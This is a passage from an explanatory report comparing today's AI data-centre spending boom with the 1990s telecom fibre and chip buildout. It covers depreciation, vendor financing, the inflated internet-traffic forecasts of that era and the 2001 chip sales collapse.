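# The AI infrastructure boom compared with the telecom and chip boom of the 1990s, the markdowns of 2000–2002 and the clean-tech bubble

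## How an investment boom is financed and how its losses are counted

An investment boom is a period of years when many companies spend heavily on the same kind of equipment, usually because a new technology seems certain to need it. The current boom is in data centres, which house the computers that train and run artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta together spent over $210 billion on buildings and equipment between July and September 2026, 84% more than a year earlier, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). The spending forecasts they have given investors for all of 2026 total $720–740 billion.

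Spending at that pace invites comparison with earlier booms, chiefly in telecom and computer chips in the late 1990s and in clean energy a decade later. The same questions apply to each: when a boom in expensive equipment ends, what happens to valuations, who records the loss, and what keeps its value? Answering them takes a little accounting and finance. Much of the confusion in arguments about booms comes from mixing up who lost what.

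### Paying for equipment

Capital expenditure, or capex, is money that a company spends on long-lived assets such as cables, factories, chips and buildings. The *Beginners' Guide to Financial Statement* (2007), from the SEC, the US markets regulator, explains that when a company buys a machine, it records the cash outflow immediately in its cash flow statement but deducts only a fraction of the price each year in its income statement. This yearly deduction is called depreciation. An asset's useful life is the number of years over which it earns money and the company charges its cost against profit.

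The accounting professor Shivaram Rajgopal gives an example in *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?* (2026). If a company pays $40,000 for a chip and expects to use it for four years, it charges $10,000 against profit each year. If it assumes eight years instead, the yearly charge falls to $5,000 and profit rises, even though the chip is the same.

Under both US and international rules, an asset's useful life is the period over which the company itself expects to use it, so two companies can give the same server different lives without either breaking a rule (Cooper 2026, *Hyperscaler depreciation*). The big cloud companies used to give servers three or four years and now give them five or six. In early 2025 Amazon cut the life of some of its equipment from six years back to five, citing the pace of AI development, while Meta went up to five and a half in the same reporting season. Cooper does not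 take this as evidence of manipulation, because companies replace equipment on different schedules, and a company that assumes too long a life will later record higher charges or a loss when it scraps the machines early. Cooper seems right about honesty, but the correction comes late. Until then an overlong life inflates profits, which is a problem in a boom, when investors are using those profits to decide how much more to invest.

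Equipment can also lose value without wearing out. If new chips do the same work for less money, an old chip that still works is worth less, because a rival can now buy the same capability more cheaply. Depreciation does not account for replacement value, which is Rajgopal's term for the cost of buying the same capability today.

Another risk is that everyone builds at once and creates overcapacity, meaning more equipment or plant than customers will pay to use at prices that cover its full cost. That cost includes construction, the return that backers expect, and running costs such as power and wages. Once the equipment is built, the construction money is already spent, so an owner with idle capacity will usually accept any price above the running cost. Prices can therefore settle far below full cost even while the equipment is in daily use.

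Overcapacity is distinct from a bubble in share prices. *Tracking the AI Boom* (EconoFact, 2025) defines a financial bubble as a rise in an asset's price well above its underlying value, and its counterpart in the real economy as a surge of building that exceeds current needs. The two typically occur together and reinforce each other, because high share prices make it cheap to raise money for building, and the building seems to justify the share prices.

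### Lenders, shareholders and an invented network

A company that cannot pay for its equipment out of earnings can borrow, which creates debt, or sell shares, which creates equity. Enterprise value is what the business is worth to shareholders and lenders together. Divestopedia's *Enterprise Value* gives the usual formula as the market value of the shares plus debt minus cash.

In a US bankruptcy, creditors, including bondholders, suppliers and employees, are paid before holders of common stock. The SEC's *Investor Bulletin* on bankruptcy warns that a bankrupt company's common stock is likely to be worthless, usually even if the company reorganises and stays in business, because the reorganisation plan cancels the old shares and creditors typically receive the new ones.

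An invented example makes the mechanics easier to follow. All the numbers in it are made up.

A hypothetical company builds a network for $10 billion, borrowing $6 billion and raising $4 billion from shareholders. At the peak of the boom, investors put its enterprise value at $15 billion. Subtracting the $6 billion of debt leaves equity worth $9 billion, more than double what the shareholders put in. Then the company fails and a trustee sells the network for $1.5 billion. Lenders recover 25% of what they lent, and shareholders get nothing. The buyer gets a working network for 15% of what it cost to build.

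Suppose the builder fails soon after the network opens, with ten years of use ahead. Competition has pushed prices down until the network brings in $700 million a year and costs $300 million a year to run, which leaves $400 million for lenders. Interest at 8% on $6 billion of debt is $480 million a year, so the builder defaults, even though customers are paying more than twice what the network costs to operate. The builder's accounts also carry $1 billion a year of depreciation.

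The buyer has the same customers at the same prices. It bought the network without borrowing and spreads the $1.5 billion purchase price over ten years, or $150 million a year. That leaves a pre-tax profit of $250 million a year, about 17% of the purchase price. The buyer could cut prices by a third and still cover its costs. If it does, rivals that still carry the full cost of building their own networks have to match those prices, which is one way the first bankruptcy in an overbuilt industry leads to others.

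Heavy debt also makes a company's share price fall by a larger percentage than the value of its business. If the value of the invented business drops by a third, from $15 billion to $10 billion, its equity drops from $9 billion to $4 billion, or 56%. When a company holds a lot of cash, its share price falls by a smaller percentage than the value of its business. A company with no debt, $4 billion in the bank and shares worth $10 billion has an enterprise value of $6 billion. If the shares halve, enterprise value falls to $1 billion, a drop of more than 80%.

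### Where the loss appears

Three sets of books record a failure like this one, and they use different words for it.

A write-down is a cut in the value of an asset in its owner's accounts, and a write-off is a cut to zero. Under the IFRS Foundation's *IAS 36 Impairment of Assets*, a company may not value an asset in its books at more than it can recover by using it or selling it, whichever is higher. For ordinary equipment, the company checks this only when there is some sign that it may have lost value. American rules add an extra test. As Rajgopal describes it, a company first adds up the future cash it expects from the equipment, without discounting for the wait, and writes the asset down to fair value only if that total is below the value in its books.

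The two tests can give very different results. Suppose the invented network, carried at $10 billion, will produce $1.05 billion of cash a year for ten years. The total is $10.5 billion, so under the American test the owner records no loss. Discounted at 8% a year, the same cash is worth about $7 billion today, and under the international rule the owner would have to cut the network's carrying value to that figure unless a sale would bring more. The absence of write-downs during a boom, particularly in American accounts, is therefore weak evidence that the equipment is worth what it cost.

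Investors and lenders record losses in their own accounts. An investor takes a markdown by lowering the stated value of a stake it still holds. Listed shares get a new market price every trading day, but a stake in a private company does not, so the investment's managers have to estimate its value and may be slow to lower it. Lenders write off whatever they will never collect.

In the example, the builder writes the network down by $8.5 billion, the lenders write off $4.5 billion, and the original $4 billion of equity is gone. These figures should not be added together, because the $8.5 billion already includes the lenders' and shareholders' losses. A newspaper might report that $13.5 billion of value had vanished, counting from the peak of $15 billion. The extra $5 billion was a paper gain that nobody ever spent on the network. Anyone who sold at the peak collected part of that gain in cash,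 and whoever bought from them lost it. *Mr. Buffett on the stock market* (Buffett and Loomis, 1999), an article drawn from talks by the investor Warren Buffett, gives the general rule that shareholders can sell pieces of a business to each other at ever-higher prices, but "no money would leave the game". As a group, they can never get more out of the business than it earns.

### How a venture fund works

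Much of the money for young companies comes from venture capital funds, which pool money from outside investors such as university endowments, pension funds and wealthy individuals. The managers typically take 2% a year in fees and 20% of the profits, according to the NYU Entrepreneurial Institute. Gaddy, Sivaram and O'Sullivan (2016), in *Venture Capital and Cleantech*, describe the usual fund as a ten-year partnership that buys stakes in ten to twenty start-ups over the first five years and collects the proceeds over the next five, when the start-ups are acquired or go public. Most of the stakes fail, as the managers expect, a few break even, and one or two must earn enough to cover everything else. For example, a hypothetical $100 million fund might spend $20 million on fees over its life and put $5 million into each of sixteen companies. If twelve return nothing and three return only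 what the fund put in, the last must return $85 million, seventeen times the fund's investment in it, for the outside investors to get their money back. This is why venture investors look for companies that could return ten to a hundred times their money, and why they dislike waiting. If a start-up cannot be sold or listed within three to five years of a major funding round, the fund is likely to write it off and refuse it more money, even if the company is still operating.

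### Technology, company, investor

Arguments about booms often confuse the usefulness of a technology, the value of the company that builds it, and the return to the people who financed it. In the invented example, the network works and its users get cheap service, but the company that built it no longer exists. The financiers' returns depended on when they bought and at what price. The early shareholder who sold at the peak more than doubled their money, the lender lost three-quarters, and the buyer out of bankruptcy did best.

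Cars and airlines are larger historical examples. Buffett and Loomis count at least 2,000 makes of car in the United States, but only three American car companies were left by the 1990s, even though the industry had changed nearly everyone's life. Buffett reckoned that, as of 1992, the country's airline companies taken together had made no money since the beginning of aviation. He picked these industries to make a point, so they are weak evidence of how often this happens.

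The economist William Nordhaus's *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004) provides better evidence on the typical case. It estimated that companies introducing new technology kept about 2.2% of its benefit between 1948 and 2001, as reported in the National Bureau of Economic Research summary *Who Gains from Innovation?* (2004). In the model behind that figure, innovators hold about 7% of the gain in the first year, and their extra profits then shrink by about 20% a year as rivals copy or improve on the product. Customers get nearly all the rest through lower prices.

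Nordhaus's figure counts only profit above the normal return on investment, so a company could capture almost none of the surplus and still pay its lenders and shareholders fairly. It is also an average, and drug makers with strong patents probably keep far more than weather forecasters do. The figure matters for valuations. Nordhaus calculated that if companies in computers, software and telecom could keep 90% of the gains from faster innovation, their combined value might rise by $6 trillion, close to the rise that took place between 1995 and 2000. At the share innovators had historically kept, the rise would be $400 billion. On those numbers, an investor who was right about the technology could still have paid about fifteen times too much for the expected gains.

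Rajgopal points out that a company can depreciate a single chip sensibly and still have made a bad investment in it, and that an old chip in good working order doesn't prove the money was well spent.

This report tests these ideas against the losses in three earlier episodes. The telecom and semiconductor buildout of the late 1990s is the closest modern case of physical overbuilding, and the years 2000–2002 provide the best record of how investors mark down public and private holdings. The report includes the clean-tech boom of 2006–2011 because venture funds were paying for factories and new materials. *Why the Silicon Valley Model Failed Cleantech*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, describes how these often needed large sums and more than five years of development.

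## The telecom and fibre buildout, 1996–2000

Between 1996 and 2000, American phone and internet companies laid far more long-distance cable than their customers would pay to use. Capital investment by listed telecom companies rose from $47 billion in 1995 to $121 billion in 2000, according to Doms's *The Boom and Bust in Information Technology Investment*, a 2004 study from the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco. By 2002 it had fallen to $49 billion. Some of the money went into mobile and local networks, but investment rose and fell most steeply among the companies that built long-haul fibre, the bundles of glass strands that carry data between cities as pulses of light. The number of firms with a nationwide fibre network grew from four in 1990 to ten in 2000, and the country's fibre grew from 143,000 route miles in 1996 to 320,000 in 2000.

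### New rules and a race to build

According to Noam's *Fundamental instability* (2006), AT&T accounted for 83% of American network activity and equipment manufacturing until 1984, when an antitrust settlement split it up. Regional companies, the "Baby Bells", kept the local lines, and AT&T competed with newer firms such as MCI and Sprint for long-distance calls. Congress passed the Telecommunications Act of 1996 to open the local markets to competition as well. New companies could lease parts of the Baby Bells' networks at regulated prices, and a Baby Bell could sell long-distance service once it had let rivals into its home territory.

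The Act also changed how investors saw the industry. Noam and a Columbia University colleague, Robert Atkinson, argued in 2001 that it replaced a patchwork of state policies with something more predictable, "unleashing a torrent of inexpensive capital". Gerena's Richmond Fed magazine article, *Beyond the Turmoil*, quotes them and a harsher critic, Solveig Singleton of the free-market Competitive Enterprise Institute, who thought regulators had led investors to expect protection for weak entrants.

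Companies also came to believe that customers would want to buy local calls, long distance, internet access and everything else from one provider. In *Boom and Bust in Telecommunications*, a Richmond Fed study, Couper, Hejkal and Wolman (2003) treat this belief as one of the causes of the boom. The belief pushed companies to grow, because a firm that wanted to sell every service needed a network almost everywhere.

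Network economics also encouraged companies to build big. Doms points out that one network reaching twenty cities is worth more than two that reach ten each. Each builder hoped to finish before its rivals, as in a patent race, and several built along the same roads. By 2000 twenty long-haul firms served Chicago and twenty served Minneapolis, up from about five in each city in 1990. A consultant in Washington, D.C., told Gerena that each company there laid its fibre next to what another had put down the month before. The mayor eventually imposed a moratorium on trenching.

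### Doubling every 100 days

A famous claim about traffic growth gave the builders reason to think that all this cable would fill up. In April 1998 the US Department of Commerce reported that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days, a rate of more than twelvefold a year. Neowin's *Wildly optimistic data drove telecoms to build fiber glut*, which reposts the opening of a 2002 newspaper article, describes more than a dozen companies building expensive networks because they believed this.

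Andrew Odlyzko, a mathematician who worked at AT&T Labs during the boom, later traced the origin of the claim in *off-topic* (Odlyzko, 2010), a message to a mailing list of network engineers. He found that the department had relied on a white paper by the internet company Inktomi, which credited Mike O'Dell of UUNET, the internet arm of the phone company WorldCom and one of the largest carriers of internet traffic. However, most of what WorldCom and UUNET people said between 1998 and 2000 seems to have been about the capacity of UUNET's own network. In May 2000 O'Dell told a Stanford conference that this capacity was doubling every four months, and at the end of that year he wrote that capacity was growing eightfold a year while traffic only doubled. A carrier can expand its network without gaining customers, so capacity is a poor measure of demand.

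The claim had a real basis, since traffic grew about a hundredfold over 1995 and 1996, when the web first reached the public. But Coffman and Odlyzko (1999), in *The Size and Growth Rate of the Internet*, which first appeared in October 1998, noted that Inktomi had used no data from after 1996. The department was therefore describing a spurt that had already ended.

Internet traffic after 1994 was hard to measure because private carriers did not publish their figures. Until then, the National Science Foundation had funded the main US internet backbone, the trunk lines between cities, and had kept good records. Coffman and Odlyzko estimated later traffic from public information. They based one check on home use. About 20 million accounts, each online for 25 hours a month and receiving about 5,000 bits a second, add up to roughly 1,000 terabytes a month, and offices should have added at least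 as much again. They based a second check on traffic through the public exchange points where carriers hand data to each other, which grew by about 100% a year from late 1996 to April 1998.

Coffman and Odlyzko (2001) estimate in *Growth of the Internet* that US backbones carried about 16 terabytes in December 1994, about 1,500 in December 1996, and between 20,000 and 35,000 in December 2000. After the spurt of 1995 and 1996, traffic roughly doubled each year, though they use "doubling" for anything from 70% to 150% growth a year. The consulting firm RHK put growth at about 200% a year, while a joint study by J.P. Morgan and McKinsey put it close to 100%. Coffman and Odlyzko worked for AT&T, which competed with the new carriers and had no reason to support their forecasts, but even RHK's figure is far below a doubling every 100 days.

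Simple arithmetic should have been enough to discredit the claim that internet traffic was doubling every three months. At that rate, traffic would have grown almost 17 million times over between the end of 1994 and the end of 2000. Odlyzko's *Internet growth* calculates that 500 million people would each have had to draw about 1.5 million bits a second, day and night. Most of them had modems that managed at best 28,000 bits a second, and used them for less than an hour a day. James Crowe, the head of the long-haul builder Level 3, was still citing the claim to financial analysts in late 2000 as proof that the supply of American fibre could not keep up with demand. Reed Hundt, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, wrote that data traffic had doubled every 90 days in 1999.

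Some builders fell back on the argument that new capacity would create its own traffic, but on two academic networks' links across the Atlantic, traffic grew more slowly than capacity. Britain's network, JANET, doubled its link to the United States in May 1998 and announced that afternoon use had already passed 80 of the new 90 megabits a second, but Coffman and Odlyzko checked the daily statistics and found that traffic had risen by less than a third. On the Swiss network's link, traffic grew by 88% a year between 1996 and early 2001 while capacity grew by 165%, and even tripling the link when it was badly congested produced only a brief spurt in traffic.

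Builders also mistakenly applied the internet's growth rate to the whole network. According to Odlyzko's slides *What caused the telecom crash*, the internet accounted for only 10% of US long-distance bandwidth at the end of 1997, while private business data lines and voice calls accounted for 45% each. Internet use was growing by 100% a year, business data by 40% and voice by 10%. Over four years at those rates, internet use would grow sixteenfold, business data almost fourfold and voice by less than half. Total demand would roughly quadruple, which matches Odlyzko's figure for the period to the end of 2001.

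Odlyzko compares this with a roughly 500-fold rise in the capacity of the country's long-distance fibre. If internet traffic had doubled every four months from the end of 1997, the slower of the two claimed rates, it would have grown about 4,000 times by the end of 2001. Internet traffic began as a tenth of the total, so the whole network would have needed about 410 times its original capacity. The industry built roughly the potential capacity that the false forecast called for, but nobody ever bought the equipment to use all of it.

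### Forty wavelengths in one strand

Laying new fibre accounts for only a small part of that 500-fold rise. Odlyzko estimates that long-distance fibre mileage grew about fivefold between the end of 1997 and the end of 2001. The other factor of 100 came from technology that let each strand carry more.

In an ordinary fibre system, a laser sends pulses of light of a single wavelength, or colour, to a detector at the other end. According to Couper and colleagues, one strand carried about 2.5 gigabits (billions of bits) a second this way in 1996. Wavelength-division multiplexing combines the beams of several lasers, each a slightly different colour, in one strand and separates them at the far end. The colours do not interfere with each other, so each works like an extra fibre. With 40 colours, the same strand carried 100 gigabits a second by 2000. The strand's capacity had doubled about every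 nine months, with no need for new trenches.

Doms gives different figures for the best equipment on the market, with eight wavelengths and 20 gigabits a second in 1996 and 160 wavelengths and 400 gigabits a second in 2000. Odlyzko's factor of 100 is larger than the increase in either source. The right multiple depends on the starting point, but even the smallest, Doms's factor of 20, is five times the growth in demand.

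If demand grew fourfold and each strand could carry at least twenty times as much, the fibre already in the ground in 1997 could have met the country's needs several times over. Digging new trenches made sense only for companies without their own fibre, and each entrant that dug one added capacity the others did not need.

The way fibre equipment works then helped push prices down. Laser Focus World's *An unsolved mystery* explains that a carrier first installs the optics and amplifiers that a strand needs to carry any light, then adds transmitter cards as customers arrive, as little as one channel at a time. On an existing route, competition could therefore push every carrier's price down to little more than the cost of a card or two. Gerena reports that the price of a high-speed link between Los Angeles and New York fell from $1.8 million a year in 2000 to $590,000 in 2001 and $194,000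 in 2002. A carrier that had borrowed against the 2000 price had lost almost nine-tenths of its income per link by 2002.

### Who paid

Couper and colleagues found that investment in communications equipment, adjusted for prices, rose from about $62 billion a year to over $135 billion during the boom. The price adjustment explains only part of this rise, since unadjusted spending also doubled from 1995 to 2000, growing by 15.5% a year in Doms's data.

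Consumer spending on telecom services grew only slightly faster during the buildout than before it, and the industry's profits fell from 1996 onwards. The internet generated a lot of traffic but little revenue. Coffman and Odlyzko put US revenue from internet connections at under $25 billion in 2000, against around $300 billion for the whole telephone industry. Mobile phones earned about twice as much as the internet with less than a tenth of its traffic, so even an accurate traffic forecast would have been a poor forecast of revenue.

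With profits falling and investment doubling, the builders had to raise outside money. They sold bonds and new shares, which were easy to sell while share prices were rising. Noam points out that rising share prices also let the builders borrow more where lenders tied credit limits to the market value of a company's assets. Wall Street analysts encouraged the building by measuring a company's progress in physical terms, such as miles of fibre, so laying cable could raise a company's value before the cable had any users. Worldwide, the telecom industry accumulated more than $1 trillion of debt.

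Equipment makers also lent customers the money to buy their products, an arrangement called vendor financing. Suppose a manufacturer sells a start-up carrier $100 million of switches that cost $60 million to make, and lends the carrier the full price. The manufacturer reports $100 million of sales and $40 million of profit, although it has spent $60 million and received nothing. The reported sale also looks like evidence of demand for equipment. If the carrier fails and the manufacturer recovers $20 million of the loan, it writes off the other $80 million and ends up $40 million worse off than if it had never made the sale.

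Suppliers commonly offer credit, which can be sound business when the customer has income, but many customers in this boom had none. Lucent, which AT&T had spun off in 1996, became the world's largest maker of telecom equipment, with revenues of $38.3 billion in the year to September 1999, according to Lazonick and March's *The Rise and Demise of Lucent Technologies*. Tech Monitor called it the most aggressive of a group of suppliers, including Nortel and Motorola, that courted start-up carriers with attractive financing. eWeek's *Vendor Financing Backfires* reported that Lucent committed $5.7 billion in credit to customers in 2000. Nortel's commitments fell from $4.1 billion at the end of that year to $2.8 billion by March 2001. One of Nortel's borrowers, NETtel, filed for bankruptcy owing up to $150 million on its credit line, and the best bid for its assets was $21.4 million.

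Lucent's dealings with Winstar are the best-documented case. Winstar sold high-speed connections to businesses over short-range radio links, and in October 1998 Lucent agreed to lend it up to $2 billion to build its network, according to the finance magazine CFO. By April 2001 Lucent had lent about $700 million. The Los Angeles Times' *Winstar Files for Bankruptcy, Blames Lucent* (2001) reports that Winstar missed roughly $75 million of interest payments, filed for bankruptcy and sued Lucent for $10 billion. The suit alleged that Lucent had broken their five-year supply agreement and forced Winstar into bankruptcy. After a later ruling in the bankruptcy case, Lucent planned a further charge of $300 million.

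In a federal court complaint, the SEC (2005) alleged that Lucent employees had hidden side agreements with customers from the company's own finance staff, and that a Winstar officer had signed a document disguising the timing of one such agreement. As a result, the SEC alleged, Lucent misrecorded a software sale to Winstar at the end of its 2000 financial year. The allegations concern particular deals and may not be typical of the industry's sales, but they show how a supplier that also lends to its customers comes under pressure to book sales early, and how hard it would be for an outsider to tell such a sale from an ordinary one.

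### How much of the fibre was in use

Histories of the crash often repeat that only 2.7% of American fibre was in use in 2002. Writers who give a source usually credit a newspaper article Yochi Dreazen wrote that year. The estimate probably came from TeleGeography, a Washington research firm that supplied much of the period's data on long-haul networks. As quoted, the figure is the share of installed fibre that was in use, which is easy to mistake for the share of working capacity that had customers.

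Laser Focus World reported another TeleGeography estimate, in which only about 10% of fibres carried any traffic and only about 10% of the available channels on those fibres were lit. The share of the network in use was therefore about 10% if measured by fibres, but about 1% if measured by all the channels those fibres could carry with full equipment. Neither figure measures how busy the equipment that carriers had switched on was, and on some routes it may have been close to full.

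The consulting firm TeleChoice studied that narrower question in 2001 and concluded that there was hardly any glut. eWeek's *Study Fiber Glut Running Out Fast* reported that TeleChoice found 63% of the routes between major cities at or near capacity and only four routes with a clear excess. According to the trade article *Is Fiber Glut Real?*, TeleChoice's reasoning was that other counts wrongly included dark fibre, the strands with no lasers attached. TeleChoice's main telecom client was Williams Communications, a long-haul carrier that had an interest in the answer and later went bankrupt.

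TeleChoice had a point about dark fibre. Strands cost little compared with the trench, so it makes sense to lay many more than needed while the ground is open, and Doms notes that low use therefore does not prove the builders irrational. But "near capacity" means little on a route where a carrier can add another channel by fitting a card. The price of the Los Angeles–New York link fell by two-thirds a year, which is better evidence of spare capacity than any of these percentages, because sellers with full networks do not cut prices that fast.

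In the cities, the cable often stopped short of the customers. The Seattle Times' *Fiber-optic lines languish under scarred city streets* (2002) reported that an estimated 95% of the cable under the city was dark, often only yards from the buildings it was supposed to connect. Companies had paid $1 million a mile or more to build these networks and could not afford the last stretch. Analysts interviewed for Fordahl's *As fiber optics companies fall, analysts question if glut to blame* (2002) also said that connections to homes and businesses were still scarce, and they blamed the new carriers' trouble on the pursuit of growth at any cost. The long-haul glut and the local shortage made each other worse, since homes with slow connections could not generate the traffic that would have filled the long-distance lines.

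### Bad forecasts or a bubble

Couper and colleagues deny that the episode was a bubble. They argue that the Act and the new technology changed the industry so much that the past was a poor guide to the future. Forecasts became very uncertain and turned out to be very wrong, so companies could lose a great deal of money even when their decisions had been reasonable.

This argument is partly right. When forecasts differ widely, the companies with the most optimistic forecasts are the ones that build, so an industry can overbuild even if its average forecast is about right. Multiplexing also changed how much a strand could carry within the time it took to plan and dig a route. The claim about traffic growth is harder to excuse. Coffman and Odlyzko published their measurements in October 1998, and telecom investment kept rising for two more years. In his slides, Odlyzko blames business plans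 made "in willful disregard of real demand", and on this one number the charge seems fair. Uncertainty about the new rules cannot explain why executives kept quoting a growth rate that simple arithmetic could refute.

Doms tackles the question with a model, and covers all business investment in information technology (IT), meaning computers, software and communications equipment. The model belongs to the Federal Reserve Board's larger model of the US economy. It starts from the yearly cost of using a piece of equipment, which Doms writes as

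UC = p(i + δ − π)

where p is the price, i the interest rate, δ the rate at which the equipment loses value through age, and π the yearly change in its price, a negative number when prices are falling. Take a $1,000 computer, with interest at 8% and ageing at 10% (both invented for the example), in a year when computer prices fall by 20%. Using it costs $80 in interest, $100 in ageing and $200 in lost resale value, or $380. A year later the same computer sells for $800, and at unchanged rates it costs $304 a year to use. As the cost falls, companies want to own more equipment, and the model works out how much they would have to buy each year to reach the most profitable amount. Doms calls this the target.

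The actual cost of using IT fell by about 6% a year in the early 1990s and over 7% a year in the late 1990s, while the cost of using other equipment rose slightly. Below, Doms compares the target with what companies actually bought, both adjusted for prices.

| Period | Growth of the target | Growth of actual IT investment |
|---|---|---|
| 1994–1998, yearly average | 24.4% | 25.2% |
| 1999 | 14.7% | 20.5% |
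| 2001 | +7.9% | −7.8% |

By 1998 companies were investing about $26 billion, or 6%, more than the target, a small gap after years of 25% growth. The gap widened in 1999 and 2000. Investment then fell below the target, but the shortfall had almost closed by the first half of 2003. On this evidence, cheaper equipment accounts for most of the boom up to 1998, and something else accounts for its last two years.

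Doms attributes much of the rise and fall in IT spending to telecom companies. They accounted for most of the increase in 2000. Their spending fell by an estimated $22 billion in 2001, more than two-thirds of the total decline, and they accounted for nearly all of the further decline in 2002. For these estimates, Doms assumes that telecom companies cut their capital spending by 20% in 2001. Listed companies reported a 25% cut, but the Census Bureau's survey found only 7%. Using the Census figure, the same calculation gives a drop of about $8 billion, or roughly a quarter of the total. Doms thinks the Census figure is too low, given the bankruptcies and the equipment makers' falling revenues, and argues that telecom's share was disproportionately large under a wide range of assumptions.

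The dot-coms, young internet companies whose shares soared in the same years, seem to have mattered less. Doms estimates their part in two ways, from venture capital spending and from employment in similar industries, and attributes to them about 5–7% of the rise in IT spending and 8–13% of the fall. The first estimate assumes that start-ups spent 5% of their venture capital on IT, which looks low for companies whose main equipment was servers, so the true share may be higher.

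The model's good fit to 1998 does not show that telecom investment was sound in those years. The model covers the IT spending of all American businesses together, so telecom companies could have been overinvesting from 1996 while banks and retailers kept the total close to the target. It also takes the fall in prices as given and estimates how much equipment companies should want at those prices, not whether the owner of a particular network could earn back its cost. Doms also warns that the official price data are poor, especially for software and communications gear, and that the model's parameters may change over time.

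The unexplained part does not directly measure waste, because companies may have replaced their PCs early in the late 1990s, when new software needed faster machines, and then kept the next ones for longer. That would produce the same overshoot followed by a shortfall without anyone misjudging demand. Doms finds this plausible but cannot quantify it. Fixing old computers for the year 2000 was a minor cause. At its peak in 1998, it accounted for about $8 billion of roughly $300 billion in software and hardware spending.

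Doms also uses productivity as a test. Output per hour grew by 3.1% a year from 1995 to 2003, up from 1.4% a year over the previous two decades, whereas it should have suffered if companies had bought a lot of useless equipment. This is decent evidence that most buyers of IT got some value from it. It is much weaker evidence that the companies that built the networks did well, because a carrier selling bandwidth below its full cost makes its customers more productive while it loses money itself.

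Noam offers a third explanation, that the economics of networks can produce a surplus even without bad luck or bad judgement. Networks are expensive to build but cheap to run, take years to plan, and cost less per customer as they grow. Each company therefore has a reason to build ahead of demand and cut prices to win market share, and the surplus becomes visible only after the cable is in the ground. Spending on long-haul networks grew by 29% a year from 1996 to 2001, even as circuit prices fell by 50–70% a year from 1998. Noam expects such cycles to recur as long as telecom companies compete, but the historical support for this is thin. US phone records going back to 1875 show steady growth in almost every year outside the Depression, which Noam attributes to a regulated monopoly that no longer exists. The only earlier period of open competition, around 1900, left too little financial data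 to tell whether it ended the same way.

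## Chips and network equipment, 1999–2002

Carriers bought routers and switches from equipment makers, which in turn bought chips and lasers from their own suppliers. When the carriers cut back, the declines were steeper further down the supply chain. Listed American telecom companies cut capital investment by about a quarter in 2001. World chip sales fell by almost a third that year, and sales of chipmaking machines fell by two-fifths. By December the largest maker of fibre-optic components was selling less than a third of what it had sold a year earlier. The carriers' cuts do not explain all of these declines, because chips also go into computers and mobile phones. But equipment suppliers tend to have bigger booms and slumps than their customers, even when nobody makes a mistake.

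### How a slowdown becomes a slump

A company buys equipment to replace what has worn out and to serve growth. Replacement is steady, but growth can change quickly, so a supplier's sales depend heavily on how fast its customers are growing. Economists call this effect the accelerator. Suppose a carrier owns 100 units of equipment, all in use, and replaces 10 of them a year. If its traffic grows by 20%, it needs 20 extra units and orders 30 in all. If traffic grows by only 5%, it needs 5 extra units and orders 15, so its supplier's sales halve even though traffic is still growing. If traffic shrinks by 10%, the carrier needs only the 90 units that haven't worn out and can order nothing.

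The equipment maker's own suppliers suffer even more. If the equipment maker built a factory to make 30 units a year and gets orders for 15, half the factory sits idle. The company then has no reason to buy machine tools, even to replace old ones, until orders recover or enough of its machines wear out.

Shortages make the swing larger through double ordering, in which buyers who fear going without place the same order with several suppliers or order more than they need. Suppose a buyer needs 100 units and orders 100 from each of two suppliers, intending to accept whichever delivery comes first and cancel the other. The suppliers then have orders for 200 units. When the shortage eases, the buyer needs 90 units, has 30 in stock and has no reason to order twice, so it orders 60. Total orders have fallen by 70%, although the buyer's need has fallen by only 10%. Of the 140-unit drop, 100 units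 were duplicate orders, 30 are covered by stock, and only 10 reflect weaker demand.

Double ordering also reinforces itself, because a longer order book means longer waits, which give buyers more reason to order twice. Suppliers may then build to meet the inflated orders. *When Do Minor Shortages Inflate to Great Bubbles?* (Goncalves, 2002) gives the example of Intel, which ran short of Pentium III processors in November 1999 and planned to bring in a new plant early in 2000. Later in 2000, Intel warned of disappointing revenue and partly blamed cancelled orders from large customers.

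### Chip sales and the people who forecast them

World chip sales rose 37% to $204 billion in 2000, according to the Indian technology news site CIOL (2001). Sales of microprocessors, the main chips in personal computers, rose 17%. Sales of flash memory more than doubled, and sales of programmable chips, which communications companies bought in large quantities, rose 88%.

Chip sales fell 32% to $139 billion in 2001. eWeek's *Semiconductor Sales Down* (2001) reported that August sales were 42% lower than a year earlier. The Americas had the steepest drop, at 55%, while sales in the Asia-Pacific region fell 32%. Sales of DRAM, the standard working memory in computers, had grown 40% in 2000 and were heading for a 61% fall. The research firm IC Insights expected the average price of an integrated circuit to fall by a record 16% in 2001. If prices for all chips fell by about that much, the industry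 also sold about a fifth fewer chips.

The forecasters were late at every stage. The Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA), the American chipmakers' trade body, had originally expected sales to grow by 22% in 2001, to about $250 billion. By February, growth looked likely to slip to 10%, the Los Angeles Times (2001) reported. In June the SIA forecast a fall of 14%, followed by two years of rapid growth, according to The Register's *Chip sales to fall 14% in 2001* (2001). The comparison below shows that forecast and the outcome. The forecast levels for 2002 and 2003 are calculated from the SIA's growth rates.

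| Year | SIA forecast, June 2001 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 2001 | −14%, $175.5 billion | −32%, $139 billion |
| 2002 | +20.5%, $211 billion | +1%, $141 billion |
| 2003 | +25.2%, $265 billion | +18%, $166 billion |
| 2004 | +7%, $283 billion | +28%, $213 billion |

Chip sales in 2003 were 37% below the level the SIA had forecast because its growth forecasts for 2001 and 2002 were too high. Its growth forecast for 2003 was reasonably close.

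The forecast for 2001 depended on a rebound in the second half of the year. Sales in the first half were about $78 billion, so reaching $175.5 billion would have taken about $97 billion in the second half, roughly 25% more. Vision Systems Design's *SIA reports $139 billion in sales for 2001 global chip market* (2002) gives sales of $30.5 billion in each of the last two quarters, or $61 billion in total. Customers were still using up the parts they had stockpiled. The head of the chipmaker Fairchild estimated that these stocks had fallen by $2 billion in the first quarter of 2001, to $13 billion. Some of that was ordinary working stock, but at $2 billion a quarter, clearing even half of it would have taken until the end of the year.

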